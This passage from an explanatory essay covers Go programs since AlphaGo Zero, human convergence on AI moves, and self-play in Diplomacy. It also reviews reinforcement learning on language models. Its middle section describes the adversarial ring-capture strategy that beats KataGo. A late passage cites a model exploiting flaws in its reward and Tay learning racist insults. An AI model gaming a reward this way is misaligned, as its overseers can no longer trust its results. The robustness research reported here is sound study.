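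Most of Lee's former rivals now study with the programs. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals train with KataGo and similar programs every day and copy suggested moves instead of playing in a style of their own. The article also reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. In the study of 5.8 million moves, the figure for all professionals since 1950 was about 40%. The two counts probably cover different parts of the game, so the 37% figure is weak evidence of how much Shin copies AI.

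*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* provides better evidence of convergence. It cites a replay of 300 years of human games, in which the human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often, with a steep rise after 2017.

In *go lives*, Lantz interviews Nate Morse, an American Go teacher who sees less copying among top players. Morse says professionals memorise fewer long corner sequences than they used to and concentrate on general principles of the opening. Shin sometimes points out a KataGo recommendation that he considers a mistake. Morse worries more about weaker players, who treat the program as an answer sheet and become far too sure that a move is right.

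### How far above people the programs are

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played KataGo in a three-game match and won 2–1, but with a head start. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, which is worth about 18 points. He also had five hours a game plus overtime. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not think during Shin's turns, according to the Chinese newspaper *Yangcheng Evening News* (2026), in *South Korea's Shin Jin-seo 9-dan Beats the AI KataGo!*

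Shin resigned the first game. In the second he chose the Flying Dagger, a huge corner sequence that fills much of the board and leaves less room for a comeback. Morse points out that Shin had memorised the responses from KataGo itself. Shin won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, this time by avoiding fights, as *Seoul Shinmun* (2026) reported in *A 'Human Victory' over the AI God of Go*.

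The match is evidence that the best programs are still clearly stronger than the best human, by something like two stones under these conditions. Taken literally, the last result means that Shin lost only about 7 points of his head start, but Morse doesn't believe that he could nearly hold his own in an even game. KataGo's handicap settings, which would have made it more aggressive, were turned off. Morse also says that the Chinese program FineArt beats professionals about 90% of the time in casual games with the same two-stone handicap.

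### How far they are from perfect play

Nobody knows what perfect play is on a full Go board, but programs can solve some endgames exactly. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to check KataGo on positions that it could win by half a point if it made no mistakes.

On 22 hard problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network found a winning move 58% of the time without search and 74% with a search of 100 visits. As searches grew longer, the success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo settled on a losing move and never identified the only winning one. On a larger and easier set, it played matches against a solver from winning positions and won 90.8% of them.

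These unusual positions were built so that half a point decides the game, and KataGo's mistakes in them may matter very little in ordinary play. Morse guesses that a perfect player would beat KataGo by less than 14 points, and perhaps by only about 7. He bases this on how extremely close games between top programs are. Those games are weaker evidence than they seem, because two programs with the same blind spot will not exploit it in each other's play.

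Similarly, in chess, Husna and Müller cite earlier work in which Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero, could not solve some difficult endgames with only five pieces on the board, even with its strongest network and a deep search.

### The amateur strategy that beats KataGo

In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues found a serious weakness in KataGo by training a program solely to beat it. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, appeared at a conference in 2023. The program had access to KataGo's network during training, which the team estimated took 7% to 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. It won more than 99% of games against KataGo without search and more than 97% against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman.

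The attacking program is a poor Go player and lost to a weak amateur on the team. It wins mainly by letting KataGo form a large ring around a small group of stones, then surrounding the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and a capture that size loses the game. A decent human player would see the danger many moves earlier.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without computer help during play, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program. Some people objected to calling this a human victory because a machine had found the weakness. But Pelrine still had to set up the trap on a new board each time, and chess players have long used computers to prepare for opponents.

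Other Go programs share KataGo's flaw. The attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either, and Pelrine beat Leela Zero without a computer's help. Those percentages are low, but a program that loses to weak amateurs should not win any games against a superhuman one. All three programs are open-source relatives of AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind has never released AlphaGo Zero or AlphaZero, so outsiders cannot try the attack on them.

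David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the error comes from the convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points. When a group forms a ring, the network may count the same empty points repeatedly and overestimate how much room the group has. Self-play would rarely correct this, because neither side has learned to exploit it.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already trained it on positions containing rings, and a newly trained attacker beat that version in 91% of games. The researchers then tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, which lowered the attacker's win rate to 81%. When they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, a new attacker still won 78% of games, so convolution cannot be the whole explanation.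 Most of the successful new attacks were again variations on the ring.

By August 2026 Morse considered the obvious versions of the attack patched, and said that anyone who tried them on KataGo would fail. He also expects many other weaknesses, most of them harder for people to understand. This fits the 2024 results, in which the repairs stopped old attacks but not newly trained attackers. Shin did not use the ring trick in his match.

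People who defend the word "superhuman" usually say it describes average strength. KataGo beats everyone who is simply trying to play good Go, even though it can lose to ring captures. Attacks on KataGo instead measure the worst result that any opponent can force. Morse adds that anyone who hunted for errors in Shin's play would find them too. But a professional who lost to the ring trick would probably not fall for it again the next day, whereas KataGo doesn't learn between games and will keep losing the same way until someone retrains it.

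## Attempts to carry the method beyond board games (2017 to December 2026)

Go is unusually well suited to a program that learns from its own games, and researchers gave several reasons in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Both players can see the whole board, and the rules determine who won. A computer can simulate the game perfectly, so it can produce as much practice as it needs. In self-play, the opponent is equally strong, so even a small improvement affects who wins.

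Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise easily. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," he told Quanta. Later projects tackled problems that lacked one or more of the properties that make games unusual, and many of them used human data again.

### The argument over general AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system quickly becomes more capable than the rest of the world. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He understood Hanson to be saying that progress would depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies. But AlphaGo Zero had discarded centuries of Go knowledge and become stronger, with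 a simple design from a single lab. In about two years, Go programs had also gone from never beating a professional to being far too strong for any professional to beat. He accepted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI.

Hanson replied that computer science already had simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most software still needs complicated combinations of such tools, so he thought finding another gave little evidence about whether one system could outperform the whole economy.

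Hanson was right that success in one closed game is weak evidence about the economy. Language models have since handled a very wide range of tasks with one general design, which fits Yudkowsky's view better, but they learn much of what they can do from accumulated human writing, which fits Hanson's.

### Hidden information, missing rules and too many moves

Self-play can work in games with hidden information. In January 2017 Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player Texas hold 'em. DeepMind's MuZero worked without built-in rules by learning its own model of what would happen next and using it to search. It reached superhuman play in board games and strong results on 57 Atari games.

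StarCraft II, a real-time war game, was harder because players see only the areas where they have soldiers or buildings, and a game can involve thousands of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, in 2019, but it first learned to imitate replays of human games, so it resembled AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists StarCraft among the games with huge numbers of possible actions where researchers had used human data to get started. For Dota 2, another complex video game, OpenAI had relied on rewards that experts designed carefully.

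Bakhtin and colleagues wanted to do without either. They chose Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players give orders to their units at the same time, and a player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk to each other.

Their program, DORA, could not consider every action, so a policy network proposed a few candidates. DORA then changed the orders of neighbouring units in those candidates to look for better ones. In a two-player version of the game, it averaged 78% against top human players over 26 games, after a statistical correction for luck. It had learned entirely from self-play, so a game can have a huge number of possible actions without making human data necessary.

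### What changes with more than two players

Results were weaker in the full seven-player game. To compare two programs, the team put one copy of the first in a game with six copies of the second, so the single copy would score about 14.3% if the programs were equally good. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games, and "human start" means the team's method applied to networks first trained on human games.

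| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human start | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human start | 2.2% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |

DORA played well among copies of itself but poorly among programs that had learned from people. It even struggled against a separately trained version of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that self-play had probably led DORA to conventions incompatible with human ones.

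This could not happen in the same way in a two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option a third of the time will break even on average, whatever the opponent does. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy like this. If u(x, y) is the average result when one player uses strategy x and the other uses y, then some strategy x* satisfies

u(x*, y) ≥ v for every y

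where v is the value of the game, the result when both sides play perfectly. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy comes with this guarantee, so a program that finds one in self-play doesn't need to know how its next opponent learned to play.

The guarantee does not hold for games with three or more players, even zero-sum ones such as seven-player Diplomacy. Suppose two Diplomacy players want to attack a third. One must move a unit while the other supports exactly that move. Either player can take either role, as long as both expect the same arrangement. But a player who has learned one arrangement will fail with a partner who has learned the other.

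Even in two-player games, the mathematical guarantee covers an idealised algorithm, not a neural network that approximates it. A program that the team trained specifically to exploit DORA won 90.5% of their two-player games, much like the attacks on KataGo. Self-play can also work without a guarantee. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it had already produced a superhuman program for six-player poker.

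The human-start result is close to the comparison that DeepMind never reported for AlphaGo Zero, but it isn't a clean test. The best human-start version kept its original network for proposing moves and stopped training early, so the starting point wasn't the only difference. In addition, its opponents were programs that had learned from people, rather than people.

Later researchers used human data to keep self-play compatible with human habits. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a method that penalises a program for straying too far from a model of human play. The resulting program predicted human moves at least as well as one trained only by imitation, and played much better. In a game like Diplomacy, human data is useful partly because it shows how the other players behave, which a program cannot learn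 by playing only against itself.

### Checkable rewards and pretrained models

Mathematics has no opponent, but a program can check answers and reward correct ones. DeepMind's AlphaProof, published in *Nature* in 2025, is probably the mathematical system most similar to AlphaZero. It searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and trains on the proofs it finds. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, although it needed days of computation. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof started from a pretrained model and learned from formal proofs that people had written.

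DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, resembles AlphaGo Zero less than its name suggests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain that "zero" here means applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without first training it on example answers. A base model has already been pretrained to predict mostly human-written text, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random weights.

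Such models also learn from a much coarser signal than AlphaGo Zero, which had a training target for every move. A language model may write thousands of words before receiving one score for its final answer.

A common training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times. An attempt scores r = 1 if the answer is right and r = 0 if it is wrong, and training weights it by

A = (r − mean score) / standard deviation of the scores

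If one of eight attempts is right, it gets a weight of about +2.65, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.38. In the simplest version, an attempt's weight applies equally to all its tokens, or pieces of words. Training therefore encourages the wasted steps in a successful answer as well as the steps that solved the problem. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, Eric Jang contrasts this with AlphaGo's search, which suggests a better action at every move. Simple reinforcement learning has to isolate which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer.

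When all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward then provides no signal on the hardest problems, where a model most needs to learn something new. AlphaGo Zero never had this difficulty because every game produced a winner to learn from, even when both players moved at random.

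A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a trained model's answers to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right. For two of these problems, none of the correct answers came with correct reasoning. A program that checks only the final number would still accept those answers, whereas Lean would reject an invalid proof.

### Does this training add new abilities?

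Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable at problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. They tested models of up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and problems with images.

The trained models usually did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given many. In one experiment on new mathematics problems, training raised the share solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) from 69.1% to 63.9%. Given enough attempts, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. The trained model solved 19, all of which were among the 23. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved only one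 that the base model had missed.

The paper contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero. A language model can produce so many sequences of words that it would almost never earn a reward if it started from random text, so it needs pretraining. But pretraining also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write, and attempts that stray further are mostly nonsense. The team found that training on answers from a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

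These results are strong evidence about the training methods they tested, but pass@256 can fall even while a model learns to solve new problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, make this argument. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem with probability p = 1/8 per attempt is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, but it can make the model's answers less varied, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems. In the experiment, on two sets of hard problems, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 dropped from 75.2% to 70.6%.

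They then followed the problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model learned to solve some of them early in training, but later lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. These updates could work despite the zero-weight problem because the team used a different reward, which discouraged wrong answers even when every attempt failed.

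This is the best answer to Yue and colleagues because it explains their falling scores and finds gains that don't show in the totals, but it is not decisive. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has about a 60% chance of failing all of 256 attempts, so a problem labeled "unsolvable" may only be very unlikely to be solved. Chen and colleagues analyze this kind of noise, but they used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. Their improved method's largest gain in pass@256, from 53.3% to 63.3%, is three more problems solved in a 30-problem competition.

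Cai and colleagues obtained a larger gain, raising pass@256 across five models by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. But they gave each model a small number of worked solutions from a teacher before the reinforcement learning, so their result shows that a little outside help can make this training more productive but doesn't show what a model could discover alone.

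The dispute continued through 2026. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training improved arithmetic by changing which answers the model gave, without reshaping its internal representations of its errors. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect depends on how close the base model already is to solving a problem. That seems the most reasonable reading, since training can build on occasional successes but may teach nothing to a model that never succeeds. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training could eventually take a model beyond the abilities it started with.

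### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that AI should depend much less on human data. They think useful human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries people haven't made yet. They want agents to learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions.

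Their argument for a ceiling mainly concerns human judgement. If a person judges an agent's ideas before anyone tries them, the agent has no incentive to pursue an idea whose value that person cannot see. Move 37 illustrates their worry, since many Go players would probably have marked it down. But the argument is about the source of the reward, and an agent can learn from human text first and still receive a reward that doesn't depend on human opinion, as AlphaProof did.

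Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, goes further and aims to build systems that learn without human data. Success on problems well outside games would support Silver's view much more strongly than success at another board game. For now, the company's aim reflects that view but isn't evidence for it.

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strict limit on what systems that start from human data can achieve. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, and a computer checked the proof. OpenAI builds its agents on pretrained language models, so learning from human text did not stop them from solving a problem that mathematicians had failed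 to solve for generations.

Credit for the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI started using it after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but how much of it the agents discovered themselves depends on who is right.

The proof also doesn't show how much of the agents' ability came from pretraining, from reinforcement learning, or from running so many of them. This matters for the argument over pass@k, because when a computer can recognise a correct proof, thousands of attempts can fail as long as one succeeds. A system might therefore solve a famous problem even if reinforcement learning had added no new abilities. No one ran an equally powerful system without human data for comparison, so although human text evidently didn't prevent this result, it could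 still have made the system worse.

### Problems that no program can check

Evidence is much thinner for tasks such as giving medical advice or negotiating a contract, where no program can check whether an answer is right. Developers often train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward. This reintroduces human judgement and the ceiling that Silver and Sutton worry about. The predictions are also only a stand-in for what people want. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimising a stand-in too hard made the real results worse, or taught a model to exploit flaws in the reward.

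Domingos gave Quanta the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to engage people. By his account, Tay learned that racist insults did this best, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how much harder it is to specify a good conversation than a win in a game.

Silver and Sutton propose replacing people's opinions with measured outcomes. A health agent, for example, could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. Such measurements avoid some human prejudices, but someone still has to choose which measurements matter, and collecting them takes time. Simulation can't always speed up the collection. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robots at Berkeley, told Quanta that simulators could teach a robot arm basic physics but missed the details of touch, so even screwing on a bottle cap required practice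 in the real world.
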